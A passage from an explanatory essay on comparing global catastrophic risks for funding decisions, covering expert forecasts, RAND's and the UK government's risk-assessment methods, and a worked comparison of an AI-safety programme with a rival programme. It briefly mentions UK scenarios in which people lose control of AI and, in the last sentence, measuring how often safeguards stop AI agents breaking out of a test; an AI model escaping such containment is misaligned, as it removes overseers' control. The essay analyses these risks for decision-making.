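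The nine experts were a convenience sample. The general procedure has the same people estimate every parameter in a model, on the grounds that estimating one helps with the others. This makes the answers more consistent but loses some of the benefit of dividing the work. Cybersecurity experts know how attackers break in, but an insurer or an economist may know more about what an attack costs. Unlike extinction, ransomware attacks happen constantly, so researchers could test these experts on past attacks and check their forecasts within a year or two.

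### How governments compare the risks

Official bodies tend to avoid pooling probabilities for AI. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of six global dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security and published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis et al., 2024). RAND asked the same questions about every danger, including how it could unfold, what could reduce it and how good the evidence was. It considered deaths and the effects on ecosystems, the stability of society and people's capabilities, but didn't combine these into one score.

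They give frequencies where the evidence allows, such as roughly every 100,000 years for the impact of an asteroid about 300 metres across and about every 15,000 years for a supervolcanic eruption. For AI, they call the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and say it depends on human decisions. They doubt that even structured elicitation from experts would work for very new or poorly understood risks. They argue that comparing such different dangers mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

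The result describes well what people know about each danger and shows which links in a chain of events are least understood, which helps in choosing where to intervene. But it doesn't determine which of two programmes a funder should pay for. A funder who reads it and chooses the rival programme over the AI one is still acting as though the risk were below 1.25%.

The British government used something like divided authority in its classified 2019 National Security Risk Assessment, with specialists supplying the estimates and a wider group checking them. Departments described a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of more than 130 risks, and the department responsible for a risk usually estimated how likely the scenario was in the coming year. Assessors scored the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as human welfare and economic damage, and combined these into one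 score. Independent expert groups then challenged the results.

The government asked engineers to review the method, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reports their findings. They found that likelihood estimates were trustworthy for events with a long record, such as floods, but much less so for malicious attacks and events that had never happened. Some users of the assessment likened it to "comparing apples and oranges". The Academy recommended basing priorities on impact and preparedness, with less attention to likelihood.

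The advice to rank risks by impact suits emergency planning, because the same hospitals and generators are useful in many disasters. It would be a poor rule for choosing between the funder's two programmes. Extinction has the largest possible impact, so the AI programme would rank first whether the probability of extinction was 3% or one in a billion.

The public version of the assessment now covers 95 risks and scenarios. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), assessors place each in one of five likelihood bands, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious attacks. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen is in the 5–25% band, with a catastrophic impact. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it by a separate method instead of giving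 it its own place in these bands. Departments must also consider how AI worsens the acute risks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Jarvis (2026) mentions a further register for AI, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of it.

The grid wouldn't help much with extinction. In the tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%, and superforecasters put it at 0.0001%. Both forecasts fall in the lowest band, below 0.2%, though the experts' is 200 times higher. The highest impact level in the 2020 register started at about 1,000 deaths in the UK, so a disaster that killed just over 1,000 people could be placed at the same level as one that killed everyone.

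### Finding the inputs that decide the order

If the funder publishes the components as well as the ranks, readers can see how far each would have to move to reverse the order:

| Input | Value used | With averaged probabilities, the rival wins if it is | With averaged log odds, the AI programme wins if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk removed | 10% | Below 7.4% | Above 11.6% |
| Lives the rival saves | 10 million | Above 13.5 million | Below 8.6 million |
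| Cost of the AI programme | Same as the rival's | More than 35% higher | More than 14% lower |
| Weight on the AI experts | 50% | Below 33% | Above 57% |

Each row changes only one input. These changes are all small compared with the uncertainty about AI, so neither programme has a secure lead.

The example also leaves out several things that could change the result of the comparison, including disasters short of extinction. The tournament's two groups gave median forecasts of 12% and 2.13% that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and averaging their log odds gives about 5.2%. Subtracting the 1.07% for extinction leaves roughly 4.1% for lesser disasters with at least 800 million deaths. If the programme also removed a tenth of that risk, it would save another 3.3 million lives, for a total of 11.9 million, and would overtake the rival even with averaged log odds. Growth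 in the world's population to 10 billion would also be enough by itself to put the programme ahead.

Other omissions are matters of value. The example gives no weight to future generations, and it treats a life saved in 2090 as equal to one saved today. It also assumes the funder doesn't mind a gamble. With linear pooling, the chance that the AI programme prevents an extinction is about one in 590, while the rival is certain to save 10 million lives. Someone could accept every estimate in the example and still reasonably prefer the rival.

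The reversal points also show which research to pay for first. Suppose each group is equally likely to be right, and a study could reveal which one is before the funder had to choose. If the AI experts were right, the funder would buy the AI programme and save 24 million expected lives; otherwise it would buy the rival and save 10 million. The average is 17 million, compared with 13.5 million without the study, so the study would be worth up to 3.5 million expected lives. However uncertain an input is, it isn't worth studying for this decision unless it could plausibly cross its reversal point.

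The same calculation applies to the share of the risk that the programme would remove. If that share is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, and the risk is 1.69%, finding out which would be worth about 3.6 million lives. The two studies are almost equally valuable, but the one about the programme's effect looks more feasible. The 22 people who debated the probability of catastrophe expected that answering even one of their best questions would do little to narrow their disagreement. Engineers can already measure how often a safeguard stops AI agents from breaking out of a test, although success with today's agents might not carry over to much more capable ones.
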